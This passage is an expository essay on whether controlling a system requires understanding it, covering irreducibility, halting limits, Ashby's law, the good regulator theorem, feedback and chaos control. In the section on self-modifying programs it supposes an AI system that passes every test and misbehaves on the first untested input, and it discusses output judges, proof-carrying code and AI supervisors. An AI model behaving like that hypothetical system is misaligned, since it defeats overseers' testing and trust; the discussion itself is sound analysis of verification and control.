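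A definition of irreducibility has to cover a case that Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) noticed in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. A program might go through slightly altered versions of all the states and then correct the last one. It would not have followed the original steps, but it would not have found a shortcut either. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, therefore calls a function *f* irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) has to produce close stand-ins for *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on along the way. A stand-in is close if turning it into the true value takes at most about 1/*n* of the time that the fastest calculation of *f*(*n*) takes. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can compute such a function faster than the fastest program that lists all its values in order.

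Other parts of the idea were also proved decades ago. According to the time hierarchy theorem, there are problems that a program can solve in about *n*² log² *n* steps but that no program can solve in about *n*² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that no one can greatly speed up a universal machine, one that can run any program. A general shortcut for the universal machine would be a shortcut for every program it runs, including those for which the theorem rules one out.

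Wolfram's broader claim, that most systems with complex behaviour have no shortcut, is a conjecture. *A New Kind of Science* presents the cellular automaton Rule 110 as universal, so some questions about it have no general method of solution. But in 2023 Zwirn wrote that nobody had shown Rule 110 to be irreducible by his definition. For many systems, people know only that they have not found a shortcut. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) distinguishes this from there being no shortcut.

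A process that people can at first predict only by running it may become predictable later. Langton's ant is a point that moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. If the grid starts out white, the ant wanders with no apparent pattern for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line for ever. Zwirn remarks that a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not foresee this without simulating it. But anyone who has simulated the ant until the cycle appears can calculate where it will be after a trillion steps.

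Irreducibility also prevents only certain kinds of prediction. People can still run a program in advance on a faster computer if they know what inputs it will receive. They may also know a fact that holds for every state without knowing any particular state. If the last line of a program replaces any output above 100 with 100, the output will never exceed 100, even if there is no shortcut for predicting what the rest of the program does. Wolfram thinks people are more likely to be able to build devices that control a complex natural system if they have a model of it with simple enough rules, although predicting the system in detail may still require simulation.

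### Programs that always stop

Programmers can often avoid the halting problem by limiting how long a program runs. An instruction to repeat a calculation until it succeeds may never finish, but an instruction to repeat it until it succeeds or has failed a thousand times will. (This assumes that each attempt finishes.)

Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend this approach for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). A basic neural network already stops, because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. A language model generates text piece by piece and might in principle never produce the marker that ends it, so developers set a maximum length. An agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done, needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces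 the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, it is decidable whether the system can produce a forbidden output, because one can in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. Such a system may still behave badly. For example, a program could delete every file on a disk and then stop.

Decidable questions can also take too long to answer in practice. Every real computer has a finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for a computer that receives no further input. One can run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat itself. But a memory of *M* bits has 2^*M* possible states, and 300 bits, less than 38 bytes, have about 2 × 10^90. A machine that checked 10^18 states a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to go through them all, while the universe is about 1.4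 × 10^10 years old. Melo and colleagues suggest designing for something like 2^80 states, which the same machine could check in two weeks.

Having a finite number of states is therefore little help by itself. A proof that covers many states at once is much more useful, and such a proof depends on how the program is built. The line that replaces outputs above 100 guarantees its result in all 2 × 10^90 states, and a person can confirm this by reading that line alone.

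Melo and colleagues propose a more general version of that line. A second program, the judge, checks each output of an AI model before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. Every output that takes effect therefore meets the judge's standard, whatever the model does internally. This is a counterexample to the claim that control requires full understanding, at least for the property the judge tests, because the guarantee requires no understanding of the model.

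It does require a judge that always gives an answer and tests for the right thing. Writing a judge that rejects speeds over a given limit is easy, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every kind of harm to people. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined harm precisely. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable outputs. For example, a payment system that approves any transfer under £1,000 can still empty an account through repeated transfers.

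### Programs that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that assuming a system is finite, or that it always halts, does not adequately avoid the problem of undecidability. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though it may take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every property stated in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite systems. The proof again relies on the halting problem. A computation that stops leaves a finite record, so a program that could decide whether any finite system contains such a record could also decide whether the computation stops.

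Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters if a design has to work on hardware of any size, but it doesn't make proofs about such designs impossible. Programmers can prove with a single argument that a sorting program works for lists of every length. The theorem rules out only a method that would settle all such questions automatically.

Gumbau Mezquita's main result is about systems that rewrite their own code. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, keeping the same safety status after a change.

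Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe. He infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. A traffic-light controller might rewrite itself every Friday and Sunday night to switch between a weekday and a weekend timetable. If engineers have proved that neither timetable ever shows green in both directions, the controller will be safe in this respect for as long as it keeps alternating between them. The same kind of self-modification might make some other program unsafe, but that is no reason to doubt this one. The theorem is a real obstacle only when nobody has restricted what the changes may be.

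He has a more troubling result about testing. Suppose that inspectors test a system on inputs 0 to *t*, let it change, test the next version on inputs 0 to *t* + 1, and so on. Every version could pass its tests and still misbehave on the first untested input. Inspectors who treat the system as a black box could never tell it from a safe one, but anyone who read its code would find an instruction to behave differently after input *t*. A guarantee that extends beyond the tested conditions therefore requires some knowledge of how the system works, or of a device that limits it. This is a reason to want partial understanding of simple programs as much as complex ones.

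Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AI could supervise another. He argues that a supervisor that could fully check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is plausible if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the system is safe. But if the system must supply a proof that it is safe, the supervisor only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. For example, the program that checked the busy beaver proof did not have to be able to discover it.

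Computer scientists call this arrangement proof-carrying code. For a system that modifies itself, it could work as follows:

1. The system writes a new version of itself, together with a proof that the new version meets a specification.
2. A checker that the system cannot alter goes through the proof line by line.
3. If the proof is correct, the new version takes over. If it is not, the old version stays.

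The checker always finishes, because the proof has a finite number of lines. If the original version meets the specification, every later version will too, no matter how many changes there are or how little anyone understands the result. The specification must require that no version can tamper with the checker. Letting the system improve the checker would be harder, because Gödel also proved that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So a system could not use its present rules of proof to show that those rules are reliable.

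However, the checker will also reject some safe changes. Suppose that a new version would open a valve only if it found a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the valve will never open, but the system cannot prove this until someone has proved the conjecture. Other changes may be safe for reasons that take too long to write out or check. The system also has to wait for the checker's decision before it can use each new version. How much capability the system loses depends on how many useful changes lack a manageable proof, and the theorems do not establish that number.

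These proofs do give engineers a reason to think about proof before they build, because if they look for a proof only afterwards, they may not be able to find one for the system they have made. Melo and colleagues advise starting with a few parts that provably have the required property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, if two programs always stop, so does a program that runs one and then the other. An engineer can go on combining programs in this way until the result is too large for anyone to understand, and it will still always stop.

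## Proofs about how much a controller must know

The theorems of Turing and Rice limit what anyone can predict about programs in general. Other theorems, from cybernetics and control theory, describe what a controller needs to keep a system within chosen limits. Some seem to require that the controller match the system or contain a model of it. If this meant that somebody had to understand the system fully, these theorems would prove much of the necessity claim.

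### Counting disturbances and actions

Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states or actions available to something. Suppose a heater can be off or on and there are six kinds of weather. With the heater off, the room settles between 15 and 20 °C, depending on the weather, and turning the heater on adds three degrees.

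| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 °C | 18 °C |
| 2 | 16 °C | 19 °C |
| 3 | 17 °C | 20 °C |
| 4 | 18 °C | 21 °C |
| 5 | 19 °C | 22 °C |
| 6 | 20 °C | 23 °C |

The controller sees the weather and then chooses a column. If it turns the heater on in the first three kinds of weather and off in the others, the room will always be at 18, 19 or 20 °C. No rule can leave fewer than three temperatures. Each temperature occurs only once in a column, so a controller with two columns can produce the same temperature in at most two of the six kinds of weather. In any such table, *r* disturbances and *c* actions leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

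A heater with three settings, adding 0, 2 or 4 degrees, could keep the room at 19 or 20 °C, and one with six settings, from 0 to 5 degrees, could keep it at exactly 20 °C. But the law gives only a minimum, which a controller may be unable to reach. If the heater added ten degrees instead of three, the two columns would have no temperature in common, and each of the six kinds of weather would lead to a different temperature whatever the controller did.

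Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of actions

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the six kinds of weather have a variety of about 2.58 and the two settings have a variety of 1. The difference is about 1.58 bits, the logarithm of 3.

If some disturbances are more common than others, one can replace the counts with entropy, *H*, which measures in bits how uncertain something is. Ashby proved that

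*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(disturbance) + *H*(action | disturbance) − *H*(action)

The middle term on the right is the uncertainty that remains about the controller's action once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the controller follows a fixed rule. A controller that acts partly at random therefore benefits less from having many actions.

Both versions assume that only the controller reduces the effect of disturbances. In the table, this means that no temperature occurs twice in a column. In the entropy version, it means that if the controller always did the same thing, the outcome would be at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Ashby also showed that if each outcome can occur *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). For example, insulation might make the six kinds of weather affect the room in pairs, with both kinds in a pair having the same effect, so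 that *k* is 2. The minimum is then 6/4, or 1.5, and since the number of temperatures must be whole, at least two remain.

The law's slogan, "only variety can destroy variety", leaves this assumption out. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, objects to the slogan because buffering can reduce variety too. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a quite complex environment. This is a fair objection to the slogan but not to the theorem. Ashby remarked that no experiment or new invention could overthrow the law, because it is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a table. People still have to examine a particular system to find out whether it has a table of the right kind.

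### As complex as what it controls?

In the essay that proposes the law about intelligence and understanding, Dyson writes that, under Ashby's law, an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Many others read Ashby's law similarly. Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* states that the regulator must have at least as much variety as the system, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) states that the regulator must match the system's number of states.

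The heated room shows why this is wrong. The air in an ordinary room contains about 10²⁷ molecules, which can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but a thermostat needs only two states because almost none of the differences between arrangements matter to the people in the room. The law applies only to disturbances that would change the variables somebody cares about, and the control needed depends on which outcomes that person will accept. If anything from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable, two heater settings are enough for the six kinds of weather. If only 20 °C is acceptable, the controller needs six settings, although the room is no more complex.

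Larger systems do tend to need more capable controllers. Ashby attributed this to the fact that more parts usually mean more places where a disturbance can enter and more uncertainty about the system's starting state. He argued that size itself is irrelevant. Disturbances may also be less varied than they look. If two windows can each be open or shut, there are four combinations, but only two if the occupants always open and shut them together. Someone who discovers such a pattern may be able to control a system that had seemed beyond the controller's capacity. The only knowledge of the system that helps here is knowledge of how its disturbances occur together.

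The law also limits how fast a controller can work, because information about a disturbance must pass through the controller to affect the response. Ashby gives the example of a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these two channels carry about 6.3 bits a second. If gusts, traffic and shoals together require more than that, the captain cannot fully counter them, however well he understands the ship.

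### Must every good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a stronger-sounding result, a proof that anyone who wants to regulate a system has to model it. They thought this would reassure designers that starting work on an airport's traffic control by modeling the traffic would not be wasted effort. They also concluded that the brain must model its surroundings.

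In their setting, an event in the system and a response by the controller jointly determine an outcome. The best controllers are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that one of the best controllers sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Making one of these responses slightly more frequent, and the other less so, would make the outcomes more unequal in probability. That would lower the entropy.
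3. The controller would then not have been one of the best, so all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome.
4. It can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the rest without changing any outcome.

The resulting rule assigns exactly one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a controller that follows this rule a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping".

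The title overstates this result. Step 4 shows that one of the best controllers *can* follow such a rule, not that all of them must. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters warms the room equally well either way, so it may be as good as any other, but it does not assign one response to each event. Conant and Ashby admit that such controllers exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". The proof therefore does not establish that every good regulator is a model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, crediting earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth.

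A "model" here also need only be a mapping from events to responses. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it qualifies, though it cannot predict anything. If the same response happened to be best for every event, a controller that ignored the system altogether would qualify too. Low entropy means only that the outcomes vary little. A heating system that always kept an office at 35 °C would get a perfect score, even though someone who wanted 20 °C would not consider it under control.

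The theorem is even harder to apply outside its simple setting, because the proof assumes that the controller can match its response to the exact event, and many real controllers can detect only part of what happens. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem inspiring but not immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

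### Removing the last of the error

In control theory, a more exact result does show that some controllers need a model, though only of part of their world. It concerns controllers that use feedback. A controller that responds only to errors has to wait for one to occur, a disadvantage that Conant and Ashby illustrate with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. In a stream of ice-cold air, however, the cow's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. For a controller that has to wait for an error, the question is whether the error goes away once the controller responds.

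Let *y* be the deviation from the value people want, *y*′ the rate at which it changes, *u* the controller's push and *d* a disturbance. Suppose that the system obeys

*y*′ = −*y* + *u* + *d*

and that *d* is always 1. With no control, *y* settles at 1. A simple feedback controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, say *u* = −9*y*. The equation becomes *y*′ = −10*y* + 1, and *y* settles at 0.1. It cannot settle at zero, because there this controller would stop pushing and the disturbance would move *y* away again. Pushing harder, with *u* = −99*y*, reduces the error to 0.01 but never to nothing.

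Integral action removes it. The controller keeps a running total of past error, *z*, which grows at the rate *z*′ = *y*, and also pushes in proportion to this total:

*u* = −9*y* − 16*z*

The system can come to rest only when *z* stops changing, which means *y* is zero. By then *z* has reached 1/16, so the controller pushes with a force of exactly −1 and cancels the disturbance. If both *y* and *z* start at zero, the deviation rises to about 0.08 and is below 0.001 three time units after the start.

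This works because a constant disturbance and an integrator with no error obey the same equation. The disturbance satisfies *d*′ = 0, and the integrator satisfies *z*′ = 0 when *y* is zero. The integrator can therefore hold a constant output without any error. The controller does not need the size of the disturbance as an input. If *d* jumped to 5, *z* would rise to 5/16 and the error would return to zero.

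If *d* instead rises and falls as the sine of time, the same controller leaves an error that swings about 0.055 either side of zero. To cancel this wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency, which can keep producing the wave by itself. This is an instance of the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in the 1970s for linear systems whose laws do not change with time. To remove all lasting error caused by a given class of signals, even when the system differs a little from what the designer assumed, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those signals. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a version for systems with several inputs and outputs. It also shows that a controller needs the internal model to follow a moving target, even without any disturbance.

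The controller needs a model of the signals, not of the system it controls. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that the principle requires no knowledge of the system beyond what is needed to keep it stable. In the example, if the first term were −2*y* instead of −*y*, the integral controller would still bring the error to zero. The designer does have to get some things right, such as the direction in which *u* pushes *y*. If that direction were reversed, the controller would make every deviation larger.

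The principle also sets a very high standard, since it is about removing the error completely. Ruffini's example is an ordinary on/off thermostat, which has no integrator and lets the temperature drift within a narrow band, yet people are satisfied with it. Similarly, if a deviation of 0.2 is acceptable, the simple controller that leaves an error of 0.1 is good enough, even though it contains no model of the disturbance.

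Requiring an exact copy of the outside signals is also unrealistic in practice, according to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), which examines how far engineers can relax the requirement. Integral control, which the paper regards as the clearest success of regulation theory, avoids much of the difficulty because the controller has to copy only the fact that the signals are constant. Ruffini writes that nonlinear systems have, in general, no complete equivalent of the principle. One version of the theorem assumes that the controller can run without responding to anything once the system has reached its target. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when the controller has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin.

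### Models that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the claim that every good regulator has a model, without Conant and Ashby's extra assumptions. They do this by changing what it means to have a model. In their theory, an observer may attribute beliefs to a controller as long as those beliefs change in a way that makes sense given what the controller does and senses.

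For example, suppose that a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and that the temperature rises by one degree a minute when the heating is on and falls by one degree a minute when it is off. Once this cycle is running, the temperature is always 19 or 20 °C when the thermostat is in its "on" state, and 20 or 21 °C when it is in its "off" state. An observer can treat these pairs of temperatures as the thermostat's beliefs. A thermostat that "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 °C should expect 20 or 21 °C after another minute of heating. If it then senses 21 °C, it switches to the "off" state, where its belief includes 21 °C.

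Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good controller as having beliefs about its surroundings. They call a controller good if some set of joint states of the controller and its surroundings contains only permitted states, and the pair never leaves that set once in it. For each state of the controller, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can go with it in this set. These lists always behave as consistent beliefs, according to which the goal is being met. The converse also holds, so if an observer can attribute suitable beliefs about the real surroundings, regulation is possible from some starting state. The proof covers systems that move in steps and involve no chance, including those whose controllers see only part of their surroundings.

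The model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open but has only one state, so its "belief" about the door can never change. Under the theorem, it still counts as having a model. At the other extreme, a detective looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect what the detective has actually learned. Virgo and colleagues therefore, unlike Conant and Ashby, do not advise designers to begin by building a model. Their theorem also does not support the idea that control requires understanding, since meeting a condition that a doorstop also meets is not evidence of understanding.

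### How much a controller shares with its world

Ruffini tries to measure what a controller has in common with its world, without requiring the controller to contain a replica of the world. He treats the world, *W*, and the controller, *R*, as computer programs. The complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so a steady temperature record has low complexity and an erratic one has high. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the controller reduces the output's complexity. The shared information, *M*, is the number of bits saved by describing the world and the controller together instead of separately.

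An observer who sees the output can ask which pair of programs produced it. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, Ruffini proves that

probability of a given pair ≤ *C* × 2^(*M* − Δ)

where *C* is a constant. Suppose that the controller simplifies the output by 100 bits. The limit on the probability of a pair that shares 90 bits is then about a thousand times lower than the limit for a pair that shares 100. Ruffini concludes that the better a controller simplifies its world, the less likely it is to share little information with it. By this measure even the on/off thermostat carries a very compressed model, because its design reflects the facts that heating raises the temperature and that a room responds slowly.

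The inequality limits the probability of only one pair at a time, so that conclusion does not follow from it. For example, suppose a machine plays a recording of a million random bits until something presses its "off" button. A device that only presses the button replaces the noise with silence, so Δ is about a million. Yet the device's program may be only a few bits long, in which case it can share at most a few bits of information with the recording. Each possible recording is extremely improbable, but there are 2^1,000,000 of them, and their probabilities add up. A controller can therefore have a very large effect on something about which it contains almost no information, if there is a simple switch for it to use.

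Ruffini's measure also resembles Conant and Ashby's in giving better scores to regular outputs, whether or not anybody wanted them. No program can calculate the complexity of every output, so he suggests estimating it with ordinary compression software.

### Whose knowledge the theorems concern

In all these theorems, the controller must have the variety, the internal model or the shared information, and the controller may be a person but usually is not. Ashby's scheme separates the person who chooses a target from the regulator that achieves it. If the regulator can hold any of several outcomes against every disturbance, the person has complete control by naming one. In the heated room, someone could choose between 20 and 21 °C in all six kinds of weather if the heater had seven settings, from 0 to 6 degrees. The extra choice requires one more heater setting, but the person choosing need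 not know anything about the weather.

The law of requisite variety does apply to a person who is the controller. Ashby imagines a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general reports for eight hours a day, at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. A better understanding of warfare might help the general choose which reports to ask for, but it would not increase the amount of information the signallers can send.

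Chin and colleagues list four things that people need to be in control: requisite variety; the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with the larger ones. They do not list full understanding, though some knowledge is useful for each.

A controller can contain a model that no one deliberately put there. Conant and Ashby allow that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", as presumably happened with temperature regulation in cows. The internal model principle likewise applies to what a controller contains, however it got there. A designer who wants a guarantee in advance does need to know what kinds of disturbance to expect, which way the controls push, and roughly how strongly. These are facts about a few relations between the controller and the system, and engineers can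 often establish them without being able to explain the system's inner workings.

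## Feedback control of uncertain and chaotic systems

Feedback is the main reason to doubt that controlling a system requires predicting its behavior. It reduces the need for prediction by an amount that depends on the system, and engineers can calculate that amount for some systems.

### An accurate amplifier from inaccurate parts

In the 1920s, telephone engineers needed amplifiers with a constant gain (the ratio of output to input), but the gain of a vacuum tube changed with its age, its temperature and its power supply. Harold Black of Bell Labs found a solution in 1927. He built an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and subtracted a fixed fraction of its output from its input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by *A*, and the fraction is *β*, the gain of the whole circuit is

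*A*/(1 + *Aβ*)

Suppose that *β* is 0.01. If *A* is 100,000, the circuit's gain is 99.90. If *A* then halves to 50,000, the circuit's gain falls by only 0.1 per cent, to 99.80, and nobody needs to know why *A* fell.

To achieve this, Black gave up most of the gain, which fell from 100,000 to about 100. The circuit also depends heavily on *β*. If *β* drifts from 0.01 to 0.011, the gain drops to 90.8, and extra amplification will not restore it. But a few resistors can set *β*, and engineers can make resistors much more accurately than tubes. They therefore need precise knowledge of the simple resistor circuit but only rough knowledge of the complicated amplifier.

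### Guarantees for a whole set of systems

Robust control extends this idea. An engineer describes a bounded set of possible systems instead of one exact model, and proves that the controller works for every system in the set.

The small-gain theorem is a basic tool for such proofs. It applies to two stable systems in a loop, where the output of each is the input of the other. If the first makes signals at most *a* times as large, the second makes them at most *b* times as large, and *ab* is less than 1, then the loop is stable because every signal shrinks on its way round. If *ab* is 0.8, a signal of size 1 comes back no larger than 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, and the original and its echoes add up to at most 5.

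To use the theorem, the engineer puts everything unknown into one of the two systems. In Black's circuit, the unknown part is the error in the amplifier's gain, as a fraction of the nominal 100,000. The rest of the loop multiplies the output of this part by *Aβ*/(1 + *Aβ*), or 0.999, ignoring signal delays. The theorem then guarantees stability for any stable error of up to 100 per cent, whether it comes from one worn tube or from a thousand interacting causes.

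Such a guarantee holds however complicated the unknown part is, provided the engineer gets the bound right. The condition is stricter than necessary, since many loops in which *ab* exceeds 1 are also stable because the echoes partly cancel.

Aircraft designers commonly use a simpler version. According to Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, flight control requirements usually say that the aircraft must remain stable if the response around the control loop is twice or half as strong as expected, or if its timing is off by 45 degrees of a cycle. Grauer warns that these requirements consider one error at a time, so an aircraft can meet both and still have very little tolerance for small errors in strength and timing that occur together.

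### Holding a chaotic map still

Black's circuit is at least easy to predict. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a while however good the model is. The standard example is the logistic map:

next *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and *r* is an adjustable setting. When *r* is 3.9, the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point at about 0.7436, which means that if *x* is ever exactly at that point, it stays there.

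The exact value of the fixed point is 0.74358974..., so starting the map at 0.7436 introduces an error of about 0.00001. The error nearly doubles at each step, so a forecast that *x* will stay where it is soon fails. The value of *x* is 0.750 after ten steps, 0.58 after fifteen and 0.17 after seventeen. Starting ten times closer to the fixed point would keep the forecast good for only three or four more steps.

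AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could not make certain long-range predictions about chaotic systems, and so could not carry out plans that depend on them. This is correct for a plan that is started and then left alone, but not for a controller that keeps measuring the system.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) how to control a chaotic system with very small adjustments. Such a system typically contains infinitely many regular motions, all unstable, and passes close to each one from time to time. The controller waits until the system comes close to the desired motion, then makes small changes to a setting to keep it there.

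Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, work this out for the logistic map. If *x* is a small distance *d* from the fixed point, and the controller changes *r* by Δ*r*, the distance after the next step is approximately

−1.9*d* + 0.19Δ*r*

The controller should therefore make Δ*r* about ten times *d*. If *x* is 0.01 too high, the controller raises *r* by about 0.1, to 4.0. The next value of *x* is less than 0.001 from the fixed point, whereas without the correction it would have been 0.019 away. A second correction, of less than 0.01, brings *x* to within 0.00001 of the fixed point.

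This controller uses a prediction only one step ahead, and only near one point. It needs three numbers: where the fixed point is, how fast deviations grow there, and how strongly *r* acts. These don't have to be very exact. For small deviations, any multiplier between about 5 and 15 works in place of 10. Someone could measure all three without knowing the equation, and Ott and colleagues designed their method for that situation.

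Chaos even has advantages for control. Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, call it a paradox that the sensitivity which rules out long-range prediction also lets people control these systems with tiny changes. A controller can hold the same system in any of many different motions, and can switch between them by turning off the control and waiting for the system to approach the next one. They suggest that engineers might deliberately build chaos into a machine that has to serve several purposes.

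### A ribbon in a magnetic field

William Ditto and colleagues first tried the method in a laboratory in 1990, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe. They clamped the lower end of a metal ribbon 10 centimetres long, 3 millimetres wide and 0.025 millimetres thick, and left the rest free to sway. The ribbon's stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. When the field rose and fell 0.85 times a second, the ribbon swayed chaotically.

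Ditto's group had no equations for the ribbon. They measured its position once per cycle of the field, plotted each of 2,350 measurements against the next, and looked for a fixed point, a position to which the ribbon returned after one cycle. They used nearby points to estimate how fast deviations from it grew or shrank, then changed the steady part of the field slightly to see how far the fixed point moved. Noise in the measurements made these estimates imperfect, but the controller used them to keep the ribbon in a regular motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with corrections of no more than 9 per cent.

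Other groups have since controlled chaotic circuits, chemical reactions, convection in fluids and a piece of rabbit heart muscle. Rajarshi Roy and colleagues stabilised a laser's output, but when the laser was producing a lot of green light, changing the power supplied to it was enough to make them lose control, and they had to readjust the controller. Later methods tracked the desired motion as conditions changed. Boccaletti and colleagues noted in 2000 that controlling patterns spread out in space, such as turbulence, was still an open problem.

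### How much the controller has to measure

A controller that cannot forecast needs new information, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount. In the logistic map, suppose *x* is known only to lie in a small interval around the fixed point. After one step, the interval is 1.9 times as wide. Changing *r* moves the interval but hardly narrows it, so only a measurement can reduce the uncertainty.

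The smallest measurement is one bit, which could show whether *x* is in the left or the right half of the interval. With one bit at every step, the interval's width is multiplied by 1.9/2, or 0.95, each time, so the uncertainty slowly disappears. Nine bits in every ten steps would be too few, because the interval would widen by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and the nine bits would narrow it by a factor of only 512. For the uncertainty to shrink, the controller needs an average of more than log₂(1.9), or about 0.93, bits per step.

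*Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) proves this for a broad class of nonlinear systems near a fixed point. If deviations can grow in several independent directions, the required rate is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors, and directions in which deviations shrink add nothing. The rate therefore depends on how unstable the system is rather than on how many parts it has. A system with a million parts and one unstable direction, with a growth factor of 1.9, needs the same 0.93 bits per step as the logistic map. Ten separate logistic maps, each at its fixed point, need 9.3 bits per step.

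Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, repeats the common misreading of Ashby's law as requiring a controller to be as complex as whatever it controls. His practical advice, to rely more on feedback the less predictable a situation is, is easier to defend. He reports that traffic lights that adjust to the traffic perform close to optimally, whether the roads are empty or full.

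The theorem gives the amount of information needed about the system's present state, assuming that the controller already knows how the system responds. If deviations grew by a factor of 2.1 instead of 1.9, one bit per step would no longer be enough. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies the problem for controllers that do not know such factors exactly. Nair and colleagues also assume that every message arrives without error and that no outside disturbance affects the system.

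Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) prove in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* that a high average data rate may not be enough to stabilize a linear system under random disturbances when the communication link can fail. If messages go missing at random and deviations grow by a factor of 1.9, no controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded once more than 1/1.9², or about 28 per cent, of the messages are lost. This is true however detailed the remaining messages are, because they arrive too late after a long enough run of losses.

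### Delay, weak controls and hidden variables

When measurements are delayed, control again requires prediction. If each measurement of the logistic map reaches the controller one step late, *x* has by then crossed to the other side of the fixed point and is almost twice as far from it, and the controller may have changed *r* in the meantime. With up-to-date measurements, any multiplier between about 5 and 15 worked. With measurements one step old, only multipliers between −5.2 and −4.7 work, and with measurements two steps old, none does.

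*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts Ott and colleagues' method to systems that move as fast as the controller or faster, by forecasting the system's behaviour and calculating each correction one or more cycles before applying it. The forecast has to cover only the delay, but it becomes less accurate as the delay gets longer. In the logistic map, a measurement error of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.06 after ten steps. The premise that control requires foresight is therefore true only for the period before the controller's next correction takes effect.

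Weak controls work only near the fixed point. If *r* can change by at most 0.1, the controller can bring *x* straight back only from within about 0.01 of that point. Beyond about 0.02, even the largest correction can't stop the deviation from growing. The controller then has to wait until *x* happens to come close again, and a limit ten times smaller makes the average wait about ten times longer. Noise can also push *x* out of this range. Ott and colleagues found in simulations that a noisy system alternates between long periods under control and bursts of chaos.

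In the logistic map a burst only delays control, because *x* always comes back, but most unstable machines do not come back on their own. Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked for Honeywell, reminded his colleagues that feedback makes an unstable system stable only within a limited range of conditions. One of his examples is the prototype of the Gripen fighter, an unstable aircraft that crashed on landing in 1989. The pilot survived, but waiting would not have returned the aircraft to level flight.

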